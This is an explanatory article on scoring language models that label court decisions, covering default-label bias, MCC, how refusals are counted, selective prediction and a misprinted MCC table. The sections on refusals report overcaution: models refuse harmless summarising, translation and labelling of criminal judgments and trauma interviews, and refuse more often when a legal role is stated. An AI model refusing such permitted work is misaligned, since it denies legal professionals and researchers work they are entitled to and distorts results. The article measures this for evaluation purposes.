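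Micro-averaged MCC adds up the cells for all the labels, then applies the formula once. Tamura and colleagues show that for r labels the result is (r × accuracy − 1) / (r − 1), which is accuracy on a different scale. The program in the example scores 0.57 and the constant answer "denied" scores 0.40, so readers of a three-label MCC need to know which version it is.

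## Do language models fall back on a default label when they classify court decisions?

Some language models fall back on a default label, and the same model can do so on one task but not on another. The evidence comes mainly from studies published in 2026, in which researchers instructed models to classify decisions from Ukraine, France and Brazil without training them on the task.

### Ukrainian outcomes, from the facts alone

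*UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave eleven models the facts sections of 800 Ukrainian court decisions, with the rulings removed, and had them choose one of six outcomes: granted, partly granted, denied, closed, guilty, or left without consideration. "Granted" is the true label for 61% of the decisions.

NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy, 62.3%. A program that always answered "granted" would score 61%, a difference within the margin of error of about 3.4 points for 800 decisions. Nemotron labelled 97% of the "granted" decisions correctly and none of the "guilty" ones. Correct "granted" labels account for about 59 of its 62 points, so it labelled only about 8% of the other decisions correctly.

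Macro-F1 shows the problem because it gives each outcome equal weight. Always answering "granted" gives an F1 of 0.76 on that outcome and 0 on the other five, for an average of 0.127. Nemotron scored 0.227, the lowest of the seven larger models. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.394, with 86% of the "guilty" decisions right, 62% of the "granted" and 43% of the "denied". Meta's Llama 3.3 scored slightly higher in the paper's results, at 0.406, although Ovcharov names Nova Pro as the best model when the prompt has no worked examples. With three examples in the prompt, Nova Pro led with 0.438. Ovcharov reports macro-F1 for this task, not MCC.

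Nemotron's default is hard to explain by an inability to read the decisions, because on another task in the same benchmark it sorted full decisions into civil, criminal, commercial and administrative with 97.4% accuracy. A model that can recognise a criminal trial should treat "guilty" as a possible label. English instructions raised Nemotron's macro-F1 by about 0.06 and lowered Nova Pro's by about 0.05, but Nova Pro still scored higher.

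The true labels are noisy. Ovcharov extracted them with a rule-based program, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a second reader, agreed with only 70% of a sample of 50. Noise would lower every model's score, but it can't explain why Nemotron got no "guilty" decision right when Nova Pro got 86% of the same ones. Ovcharov also cites McNemar's test (p = 0.002) as confirmation that Nova Pro's higher macro-F1 is real, but the test doesn't support that lead. It counts the cases that only one of the two models gets right, so it compares accuracy, on which Nemotron is ahead.

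The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.053, less than half the constant rule's score. A model can score this low if it favours a rarer label or if many of its answers match no label.

### The same model with the ruling in view

Nemotron did much better on a test in which the models could read the whole decision, including the ruling, so they had to identify the outcome rather than forecast it. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) used 273 decisions, of which 230 (84.2%) were "granted". Nemotron's accuracy was 96.0%, with 11 decisions mislabelled, compared with 84.2% and 43 mislabelled for a rule that always answers "granted".

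A model that beats the baseline by 12 points can't be giving every decision the same label, but the gain doesn't show how accurate it is on each outcome. The table therefore lists the share of decisions with each outcome that each of the seven models labelled correctly. The last column is balanced accuracy, the average of the four shares.

| Model | Accuracy | Granted (230) | Denied (15) | Left without consideration (21) | Closed (7) | Balanced accuracy |
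|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 3 | 96.0% | 97.4% | 86.7% | 100% | 57.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Nova Pro | 92.3% | 92.2% | 93.3% | 100% | 71.4% | 89.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91.6% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 85.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 91.2% | 91.7% | 100% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | 90.4% | 66.7% | 95.2% | 100% | 88.1% |
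| Qwen3 32B | 86.8% | 85.2% | 100% | 95.2% | 85.7% | 91.5% |

Nemotron has the highest accuracy but the lowest balanced accuracy. Its low balanced accuracy is weak evidence against it, because it comes mostly from three mistakes on seven "closed" decisions. If it had classified two more of those seven correctly, its balanced accuracy would have been 92.4%, almost the best in the table.

Nemotron correctly labelled 38 of the 43 decisions that were not "granted" here, compared with about one in twelve when it had only the facts. We would expect this if a model falls back on its default label when the text leaves the outcome open. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different decisions and different sets of labels. The 273 decisions here were also easier than average, because Ovcharov started with 300 and dropped those whose labels stayed in dispute, including every "partly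 granted" one. Nemotron's own vote decided 68 of the labels, but its good result does not depend on that vote, since it scored 98.0% on the other 205, level with Llama 4 Maverick.

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered accuracy on this test. With one example of each of three rarer outcomes, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 83.2%, just below the constant rule, and Qwen3 235B's fell from 93.8% to 67.8%. Examples in roughly the natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied", gave similar results. Accuracy alone can't show whether the examples gave the models a new default label or caused other kinds of errors.

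### Implicit citations in French judgments

French courts often apply an article of the Civil Code without citing its number, and a keyword search misses those passages. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) paired passages from first-instance judgments with articles of the code and asked whether the passage applied the article's rule. Three legal experts labelled 1,015 pairs, 450 (44%) as "yes" and 565 as "no". Ten models then answered the same question, given only an instruction. For comparison, the last two rows of the table show constant rules, which give every pair the same label.

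| Model | Answers "yes" | F1 for "yes" | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 75% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 94% | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 94% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
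| Command R 35B | 96% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| SAUL-7B | 95% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 0.61 | 0.44 | undefined |
| Always "no" | 0% | 0 | 0.56 | undefined |

SAUL-7B, a model with extra training on legal text, answered "yes" to 95% of the pairs. It did so for about 95% of the pairs in which the passage applied the article and about 94% of those in which it did not, which is why its MCC is close to zero. Its F1 of 0.61 looks respectable only until one works out the score of a rule that always answers "yes":

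F1 = 2 × 450 / (2 × 450 + 565 + 0) = 0.61

Nine of the ten models have an F1 between 0.61 and 0.66, although their MCCs range from 0.03 to 0.31. Defaulting to "yes" inflates F1 here because "yes" is the positive class, but it doesn't inflate accuracy because "yes" is the less common label. SAUL-7B's accuracy is only 0.46. In the Ukrainian outcome test, the default was the most common label, so defaulting inflated accuracy instead.

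Accuracy has a different weakness on the French data, where a rule that always answers "no" scores 565 / 1,015 = 0.56, better than six of the ten models. The model with the highest accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B, also leans towards "no". It finds only 35% of the implicit citations but rejects about 88% of the other pairs. Qwen 2.5 32B, which has the highest MCC, finds 82% and rejects about 47%. The two models' MCCs differ by only 0.03, which is too little on 1,015 pairs to show which is better at telling the pairs apart. Qwen would be the better choice for missing few citations and Llama for producing a short list with few errors.

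A high share of "yes" answers is a warning sign, but models with the same share can differ in how informative they are. Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse both answered "yes" to 94% of the pairs. About 85% of Gemma's few "no" answers were right, compared with about 70% of Aya's, and Gemma's MCC is twice as high.

The way Floro and colleagues built the test probably raised these shares. They began with 40,566 candidate pairs and kept only the roughly one in ten that OpenAI's o3 model had accepted. A strong model had therefore wrongly accepted every "no" pair in the test. The ten models would probably answer "yes" less often to ordinary passages, so SAUL-7B's general rate is probably below 95%.

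The task is also hard for lawyers. The first two experts agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, and a third expert decided the rest. With the first expert's answers as the true labels and the second's as predictions, the MCC is 0.35. Qwen 2.5 32B reached 0.30 against the first expert and 0.26 against the second, so it agreed with each of them a little less than they agreed with each other. SAUL-7B reached 0.04 and 0.06.

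### Where a default answer comes from

A model may give nearly the same answer every time because its cut-off is badly placed or because it has extracted nothing relevant from the text. Floro and colleagues ran an experiment with SAUL-7B that bears on this. They passed each pair through the model and fitted a simple classifier (logistic regression) to the model's internal numerical representations. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested every pair.

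| | Classifier: yes | Classifier: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: yes | 296 | 154 | 450 |
| Experts: no | 109 | 456 | 565 |
| Total | 405 | 610 | 1,015 |

This classifier answered "yes" to 40% of the pairs and had an accuracy of 0.74 and an MCC of 0.47. When prompted, SAUL-7B had the lowest MCC of the ten models, but with a trained classifier on top it had the highest of the nine single classifiers. Its representation of the text therefore contains information about the right answer that is missing from its one-word replies. Its tendency to fall back on a default label seems to arise at least partly in the last step, when the model turns this representation into "yes" or "no".

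The experiment does not prove that a badly placed cut-off alone caused the default, because training also gave the classifier about 800 examples of what the experts meant by an implicit citation. The prompted model had none of these. A classifier that used only weighted word counts, with no language model, reached 0.41 from the same examples, so most of the gain could come from the examples rather than from SAUL-7B. The 0.47 is also slightly inflated, because Floro and colleagues chose the best of 27 configurations by the same cross-validated score that they report. One could test the cut-off more directly by keeping the prompt, recording the probability that SAUL-7B gives to "yes" for each pair, and moving the cut-off. If MCC rose substantially, the cut-off would have been the problem.

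Adding worked examples to the prompt did not have the same effect as training. With up to eight examples, half "yes" and half "no", the largest gain in MCC among three models was about 0.02. Llama 3.1 8B's share of "yes" answers rose from 22% towards 50%, but its MCC fell from 0.28 to 0.21. This suggests that a model's bias towards a label and its ability to tell cases apart can change separately.

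The instruction may matter too. Floro and colleagues told o3 to answer "no" if it was in any doubt, while the prompts for the ten models gave no rule for doubtful cases. Without such a rule, a model must fall back on some leaning of its own.

### "Civil" as a catch-all in Brazil

Language models can still fall back on a default label when the test set is balanced, even though doing so gives them no advantage in accuracy. In *LegalBench-BR*, Carvalho Neto (2026) had two commercial models sort appeals from the state court of Santa Catarina into civil, consumer, tax, administrative and criminal law. The test set had 21 cases from each area, so always choosing the same area would give an accuracy of 20%.

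Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 38% of the cases "civil". It found 81% of the civil cases, but only 40% of its "civil" answers were right. GPT-4o mini also found 81%, with a precision of 33%, so it gave the label to about half of the test set. Both models did worst on administrative law, with an F1 of 0.08 for Haiku and 0 for GPT-4o mini. Their overall accuracy was 65.7% and 60.0%, while a small Portuguese model that Carvalho Neto trained on 1,815 examples reached 87.6%.

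Both models labeled cases with weak clues "civil", and Carvalho Neto's explanation is that they have absorbed how common civil cases are in Brazilian courts. The labels could also explain it, because administrative cases often go through procedures with the same names as civil ones, and "civil" is the broadest of the five labels. Both models had an F1 of 0.92 on criminal cases, where the vocabulary is distinctive.

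On an earlier, unbalanced test set in which 78% of the cases were civil, Haiku's accuracy was 94.5%. Carvalho Neto attributes the whole fall of 29 points to the balancing, but the arithmetic does not support this. On the balanced set Haiku got 81% of the civil cases right and about 62% of the others. At those rates, its accuracy on a set that was 78% civil would be

0.78 × 0.81 + 0.22 × 0.62 = 0.77

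The change in the label mix would then account for only about 11 of the 29 points, although estimates from 21 cases per area are rough. Haiku produced the first version of the labels, and Carvalho Neto's correction rules changed only 6.3% of them. Much of the 94.5% may therefore come from Haiku's answers matching its own earlier labels. The corrections mostly moved cases from "civil" to "administrative", and a balanced set gives those cases more weight.

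### Newer models

Most of the models above date from 2024 and 2025. The few results on newer models show less sign of a single default label, though the published scores seldom measure this directly. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) extended the Ukrainian tasks to five other countries and added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In the French outcome task, the models read the facts of 810 decisions, mostly from France's highest civil and criminal court, and chose among seven outcomes. Always choosing the most common outcome would have been right on 32% of them. Sonnet 5 was right on 44.2%, the highest of nine models, though its lead over Qwen3 235B (41.0%) was not statistically significant. Haiku 4.5 was right on only 27.3%. Ovcharov also reports Cohen's kappa, which, like MCC, is zero when answers have no association with the truth. It was 0.31 for Sonnet 5 and 0.13 for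 Haiku 4.5, so neither was just repeating one label. Haiku may have scored lower partly because 9% of its answers ran to several lines and the scoring program read only the first.

In a Lithuanian task with ten subject areas, 59% of the decisions were criminal, and the nine models scored between 53% and 62%. Six scored below the constant rule, which here always answers "criminal". The kappas still ranged from 0.36 to 0.47, so the answers carried a fair amount of information. Mistral Large 3 scored 61.8%, about three points above the constant rule, with a kappa of 0.47. On the Ukrainian outcomes, Nemotron scored about one point above the constant rule but misclassified about nine in ten of the decisions outside "granted".

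Ovcharov also tested whether nine models could tell Dutch court judgments from the advisory opinions of the Procurator General, using a test set split evenly between the two. All nine scored above 99%, but the names of the two labels were usually printed in the text. After Ovcharov masked those names, Qwen3 32B fell to 52.3%, about what a constant answer or a coin toss would score, and Haiku 4.5 fell to 66.9%. Sonnet 5 stayed at 99.9%. The models that kept their scores relied on another clue, the name of the Procurator General's office in the document's metadata. Ovcharov tested no GPT or Gemini models.

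A language model can do best on the most common label without defaulting to it. In *Validate Your Authority* (2026), a benchmark on how later decisions treat earlier ones, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on the simpler set of labels, 0.79, which the paper attributes to the model's performance on the most frequent labels. For the most common label, the paper reports a precision of 0.947 and an F1 of 0.864, which imply a recall of about 0.79. If the model had defaulted to that label, its recall would be close to 1 and its precision close to the label's share of the cases.

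Asking a model to reason before it answers may not make its performance more even across labels. *LAMUS* (2026) covers a related task, labelling each sentence of US decisions by its role, such as facts or analysis. Always answering "Facts", the most common label, scores 62%. Every method did best on "Facts", with an F1 above 0.82, and stayed below 0.61 on "Analysis" and "Others". The gap between common and rare labels was widest for prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

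## What happens to the score when a model declines to answer?

The score depends on how the researcher counts the missing answers. In the example below, the same replies to 1,000 decisions give an accuracy of 0.82, 0.16 or 0.89 under different rules, although the model can barely tell the cases apart.

### How a case ends up without a label

A language model may refuse to answer, usually because safety training that teaches it to turn down harmful requests also makes it turn down harmless ones that involve violence or sex. It may also answer "cannot determine", which is correct if the judgment never mentions the point. Sometimes the scoring program fails to find the label in a reply, as probably happened with some of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers in the French outcome task. A researcher can also discard every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold.

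A paper should count refusals and unreadable answers separately, because a better scoring program will recover the unreadable answers but won't reduce refusals. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), a study that asked language models whether defendants would reoffend, sorts every reply into "yes", "no" or "refuse" and reports the refusal rate separately.

Classifiers trained for a single task seldom decline to answer. Habba, Bareket and colleagues (2023), in *The Perfect Victim*, used 855 Israeli verdicts in sexual assault cases to build one that labels how judges assessed the victim's credibility. Such a classifier may miss a relevant sentence, but it has no safety training that would make it refuse to process a verdict.

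### One set of answers, four scoring rules

Suppose a language model has to say whether each of 1,000 criminal decisions mentions a threat to a witness, and 100 of them do. The model labels 200 decisions and refuses to answer for the other 800.

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat mentioned | 3 | 19 | 78 | 100 |
| No threat mentioned | 17 | 161 | 722 | 900 |
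| Total | 20 | 180 | 800 | 1,000 |

Researchers can treat the 800 refusals in at least four ways. The last row of the next table shows a rule that always answers "no".

| Treatment of refusals | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Counted as wrong | 0.164 | −0.54, if each refusal becomes the opposite label |
| Read as "no" | 0.886 | 0.02 |
| Kept as a third label | 0.164 | 0 |
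| Always "no", no refusals | 0.90 | undefined |

**Dropped.** The model is right on 164 of the 200 decisions it labels, an accuracy of 0.82. A constant "no" would be right on 178 of the same 200, or 0.89. The MCC exposes the weakness:

(3 × 161 − 17 × 19) / √(20 × 22 × 180 × 178) = 160 / 3,755 = 0.04

This MCC is indistinguishable from zero on 200 cases. If the model had missed one more threat, its MCC would be slightly negative. But MCC doesn't account for refusals once the researcher has dropped them. A model that refused the same 800 decisions and classified the other 200 correctly would have an MCC of 1, although it would have found only 22 of the 100 threats.

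If refusals count as wrong, accuracy falls to 164 / 1,000 = 0.164. A model can't improve this score by refusing. The rule is harsh, though, because it treats a refusal like a wrong label, even though a clerk can pick out the refused decisions and read them, while nothing marks the wrong labels as wrong. The rule also fits MCC badly. The confusion matrix has no cell for refusals, so the researcher would have to enter each one as the opposite of the true label. The resulting MCC of −0.54 would suggest that the model separates the cases quite well but swaps the labels.

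Refusals may be counted as "no" without anyone deciding that they should be, for instance if the scoring program looks for the word "yes" and treats every other reply as "no". Accuracy then rises to 0.886, but 722 of the 886 correct answers are refusals, and the MCC stays close to zero, at 0.02. More refusals would raise accuracy further, up to 0.90 if the model refused every case. On a docket where most of the correct answers are "yes", the same rule would lower accuracy.

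**Kept as a third label.** The multi-class MCC introduced earlier compares accuracy with the accuracy that chance would give. The true label is never "refuse", so chance gives

0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.18 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.164

The model's accuracy is also 0.164, so its MCC is exactly 0. It gets one more "yes" and one fewer "no" right than chance would. This rule counts every decision and does not reward refusing, but it combines refusals and wrong answers in one number. The model that got all 200 of its answers right would score only 0.15, and a reader could not tell from that score whether it had refused most decisions or answered all of them poorly.

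The safest approach is to report the MCC on the answered cases, the share of cases answered, and how the researcher treated the rest. Here the MCC would be 0.04, with 20% of the decisions answered.

### Coverage and accuracy on the answered cases

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, use three measures that keep refusals and mistakes apart. Coverage is the share of cases that receive a usable label. Accuracy on the answered cases, which they call conditional accuracy, is the share of those labels that are correct. Total accuracy is the share of all cases with a correct label, so

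total accuracy = coverage × accuracy on the answered cases

In the example, 0.20 × 0.82 = 0.164, the same figure as when refusals count as wrong.

Their data concern voters, not court decisions. They had several programs infer the race of 17,998 North Carolina voters from their names, and compared the answers with the race each voter had reported. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure in the comparison. But it labelled only 50.5% of the sample, so its total accuracy was 45.1%, the lowest. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter records, labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time.

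Haiku's apparent lead came from which voters it labelled. On the 9,088 voters that both programs labelled, pyethnicity was right on 90.0% and Haiku on 89.3%. When pyethnicity labelled only as many voters as Haiku did, keeping those it was most confident about, it was right on 94.1%. Two models' accuracy on answered cases can therefore be compared only if they answered the same cases or the same share of cases.

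The missing labels would also distort a researcher's conclusions about the voters. Haiku left 75% of the Black voters unlabelled, but only 18% of the Hispanic voters. Its F1 for Black voters was 0.79 on those it labelled and 0.29 when the unlabelled ones were counted as missed. Black voters made up 25% of the full sample, but Haiku's labels implied 9.7%.

In the same sample, White voters were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of those years to which voters Haiku labeled, mainly because it tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters. When they used pyethnicity's labels for the voters Haiku left unlabeled, the error almost disappeared.

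Refusals could also distort court statistics. If a model refused rape cases more often than fraud cases, and their conviction rates differed, the conviction rate among the answered cases would not match that of the whole docket, even if every label was right.

Coverage depends on the prompt as well as the model. One version of the instruction made Haiku refuse 99% of the names in a trial. Adding the voter's county, which should make the task easier, cut Haiku's coverage from 54% to 31%.

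### Refusals on criminal judgments

No published study seems to have measured how often language models refuse to label judgments on violent or sexual offences. The closest evidence comes from studies of other tasks on criminal judgments and of labelling other texts about violence.

Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, picked 100 of the most disturbing passages from the criminal rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Of these, 89 contained sexual offences or content involving minors, and 11 contained physical violence. They asked five models that a court could run on its own computers to summarise and translate the passages. They then used three other models to check whether each reply was a refusal and whether it carried a disclaimer, such as a warning about the content.

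| Model | Refusals, summary | Refusals, translation | Disclaimers, summary | Disclaimers, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Disclaimers would also affect labelling, because a scoring program that reads only the first line would miss a label that follows one. The rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary judgments, since the researchers chose the worst passages they could find. Refusals were partly random. Wuhrmann and colleagues sent every request three times and attribute about 27% of the variation in the replies to chance, so coverage measured in a single run is uncertain.

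A sentence about the user's job can change the refusal rate. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, on topics such as violence, sex and crime. They sent each request alone, and again after a sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. They report that the legal introductions raised refusal rates by a factor of 2 to 20. The rate clearly increased for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, but barely changed for Qwen3 8B, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without an introduction.

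An earlier version of the paper, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), reports that Apertus went from 4 refusals to 34 on the 200 requests about sex when given the lawyer's introduction. For Gemma and Apertus, the legal introductions caused more refusals than a sentence telling the model that its content restrictions did not apply.

Kucherenko and colleagues then tested the models on 1,652 real paragraphs from the facts sections of 200 Swiss criminal judgments. The models had to extract the key information from each paragraph, in English, French and German. Mentioning the supreme court raised Llama's refusal rate from 19.0% to 40.3% across the three languages, and from 18.8% to 69.0% in English. Apertus's rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing, with or without the mention of the court.

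Mentioning a court does not always have this effect. When Wuhrmann and colleagues added one sentence identifying the court to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's request), the refusal rate of Llama 3.3 70B roughly halved. They ran that test once, on 500 requests. Their model was much larger than the ones Kucherenko and colleagues used, and the sentence was in a different part of the prompt, so it is hard to say which difference mattered. Researchers should measure refusals with the exact prompt they will use.

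The only measurement that involves labelling comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), which had language models assign codes to interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often because the descriptions were too graphic. Strong language in an interview almost guaranteed a refusal. By contrast, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 extracted a description of the crime from 98.75% of the Slovak criminal verdicts in the test set of *What Are the Facts?* (2025). These results differ so much that neither figure is a safe guess for a new labelling task.

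High refusal rates would hurt the score most when the scoring program counts a refusal as "no". If Llama 3.1 8B refused 69% of English paragraphs in a labelling task, and its refusals were unrelated to the factor being labelled, it could find at most 31% of the paragraphs that mention the factor. If the factor involved violence, the limit would probably be lower.

### Withholding uncertain labels on purpose

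A researcher can also make a classifier abstain when it is likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of the method on legal text. They trained classifiers on 9,000 Strasbourg cases and tested them on 1,000 later ones. The hardest of their three tasks was to identify from the facts which of 14 Convention articles the court had found violated.

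The classifier gives each answer a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the program returns the label, and otherwise it leaves the case to a human reader. Lowering the threshold increases coverage, the share of cases that get a label, but usually also increases risk, the share of returned labels that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage.

Suppose a program labels ten cases, ranked from most to least confident, and gets those at ranks 6, 9 and 10 wrong. If it returns only the top five labels, its coverage (the share of cases it answers) is 0.5 and its risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) is 0. At a coverage of 0.8, one label in eight is wrong, a risk of 0.125. If it returns all ten, the risk is 0.3. If the confidence scores were random, the risk would average 0.3 at every level of coverage. A smaller area under the curve of risk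 against coverage is therefore better.

The area also depends on how many mistakes the classifier makes. To judge the confidence scores alone, Santosh and colleagues add a measure called refinement. It is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The ten cases contain 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in two of them, so refinement is 2 / 21, or about 0.10. A perfect result is 0, and random scores would give 0.5.

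The simplest confidence score is the probability that the classifier assigns to its label. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs the same text through the network ten times, with a different random part switched off each time, and computes the score from the ten outputs. Dropout gave better results on all three tasks. For LegalBERT on the violation task, one version of dropout cut refinement from 0.148 to 0.077 and the area under the curve by about a third. Macro-F1 stayed at 0.59, because the confidence score affects only which labels the program withholds.

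Santosh and colleagues conclude that larger models are overconfident, but their detailed results on the violation task support this only when the simple probability is used as the confidence score. With that score, the large version of the legal model LexLM had worse refinement than the smaller one under all four training methods (0.186 against 0.131 with standard training). With the same version of dropout as for LegalBERT, the large model had better refinement under all four (0.078 against 0.088).

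Risk is an error rate, so like accuracy it can be misleading when one outcome is rare. Five of the 14 articles were violated in fewer than 1% of the training cases. On a test set with a similar mix, a program that always answered "not violated" for one of those articles would have a risk below 1% at any coverage. Macro-F1 would reveal the problem, but the study reports it only for classifiers that answer every case. Computing MCC at several levels of coverage would show whether the returned labels still distinguish violations from non-violations.

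### When abstaining deserves credit

Abstaining is useful in court work when the text does not settle the question, or when a mistake would be worse than having someone read the case. It is much less useful when the model refuses because the facts are graphic. Such refusals do not indicate how hard the case is to label, and they remove the most serious offences from the results.

Researchers can make "cannot determine" one of the true labels, which experts would assign to decisions whose text does not settle the question. In the multi-class MCC, abstaining on those decisions would count as correct and abstaining on any other would count as an error. In *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a classifier this way on non-legal data, with the labels YES, NO and TBD (to be decided). On 44,597 test cases it had an accuracy of 0.83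 and an F1 of 0.80 for TBD.

A model that is offered the option to abstain may not use it. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) tested nine decision models, which pick an answer from a fixed list and give a probability for each option, on customer service calls. When a caller's request matched nothing on the list, eight of the nine chose "no intent" in 6% to 27% of cases. Among general language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 85% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 29%.

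A confidence threshold did not fully make up for this. One decision model, JEV, was right on 97.1% of the requests where its probability was at least 0.9, compared with 78.7% of all requests. But the correct answer was "no intent" for 12 of its 14 confident mistakes.

If a program abstains to avoid serious mistakes, its credit for abstaining should depend on how bad a mistake is relative to a human reading. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and a human reading a penalty of d, the program should return a label only when its probability of being wrong is below d. Chandrasekaran argues that acting on insufficient evidence can do more harm than an unnecessary referral, which usually leads only to a review.

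We can apply the same costs to the 1,000 decisions above, assuming the human reader makes no mistakes. The model made 36 mistakes and refused 800 decisions, so it costs 36 + 800d. Always answering "no" costs 100, and having someone read everything costs 1,000d. The model is cheaper than reading everything only if d is above 0.18, and cheaper than always answering "no" only if d is below 0.08. No value of d meets both conditions, so the model is never the best choice. A model that refused the same 800 decisions but got the other 200 right would cost 800d, which is always less than reading everything, and less than always answering "no" if d is below 0.125.

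## What does MCC show about models trained on human rights judgments?

When half of the test cases are violations, MCC adds almost no information beyond accuracy. When the test cases have the same proportion of violations as the court's cases, MCC shows that models given only the facts of a case are weak, with most scoring between 0.1 and 0.4. One model had learned almost nothing despite an accuracy of 91%. Some labels in an older dataset are wrong, which makes both measures less reliable.

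### Four models and nine articles

Steging and colleagues trained four kinds of model to identify whether the court had found a violation of a given article. Three use counts of words and phrases. A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary that best separates the two outcomes, naive Bayes combines the evidence from each phrase as if the phrases were independent, and a random forest uses the majority vote of many decision trees. The fourth, a neural network called BERT, could process only 512 tokens (word pieces) per case, so its input covered just part of most cases.

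The researchers gave the models the procedure section of each judgment, the facts section or both, depending on the article, but never the court's legal reasoning. They balanced the labels, which left between 104 cases (Article 11) and 2,066 (Article 6). They trained on nine tenths of these, tested on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested every case. They reported accuracy and MCC for each model on each article and on all articles together, and concluded that the two measures rank the models differently except on Articles 3 and 5.

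### Arithmetic that contradicts the printed scores

That conclusion would be surprising on a balanced test set. Prevalence is 0.5, so accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, and informedness is 2 × accuracy − 1. The formula for MCC becomes

MCC = (2 × accuracy − 1) × 0.5 / √[q(1 − q)]

where q is the share of cases that the model labels "violation". Since q(1 − q) is never more than 0.25, the factor after the bracket is never less than 1. A model that does better than a coin toss therefore can't have an MCC below 2 × accuracy − 1. It scores exactly that if it uses both labels equally often. There is also a ceiling, √[(accuracy − 0.5) / (1.5 − accuracy)], which a model reaches when all its mistakes are of one kind.

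The SVM had an accuracy of 76.8% on Article 6, so its MCC must lie between 0.54 and 0.61, but the printed value is 0.311. The other articles have similar problems. The last column of this table shows every MCC moved by one article, with the first printed value going to "All".

| Article | SVM accuracy | Lowest possible MCC | MCC as printed | MCC after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.0% | 0.360 | 0.388 | 0.368 |
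| 3 | 64.5% | 0.290 | 0.368 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 65.6% | 0.312 | 0.290 | 0.311 |
| 6 | 76.8% | 0.536 | 0.311 | 0.538 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 0.362 | 0.538 | 0.361 |
| 10 | 61.6% | 0.232 | 0.361 | 0.231 |
| 11 | 65.4% | 0.308 | 0.231 | 0.310 |
| 13 | 80.4% | 0.608 | 0.310 | 0.610 |
| 14 | 76.6% | 0.532 | 0.610 | 0.532 |
| All | 69.3% | 0.386 | 0.532 | 0.388 |

Across the four models, 18 of the 40 printed MCC values are below their floor. Shifting the MCC columns by one place makes all 40 fit, apart from rounding differences of 0.001. The simplest explanation is that someone misaligned the columns when laying out the table.

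This is an inference from the arithmetic, but a later comparison in the same paper supports it. In that comparison, Steging and colleagues report the MCC of each model trained on the procedure, the facts or both. The SVM scores 0.538 on Article 6, and all 40 shifted values reappear under the articles to which the shift assigns them. No correction appears to have been published.

With the columns realigned, accuracy and MCC rank the four models in the same order on eight of the ten tasks. On Article 11, the SVM and BERT swap places, but their accuracies differ by only 0.2 points on 104 cases. On Article 13, naive Bayes and the random forest swap places, and their MCCs differ by 0.001. With the columns misaligned, the orders match only on Articles 3 and 5, so the claim about rankings evidently came from the misprint.

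### What is left for MCC on a balanced test set

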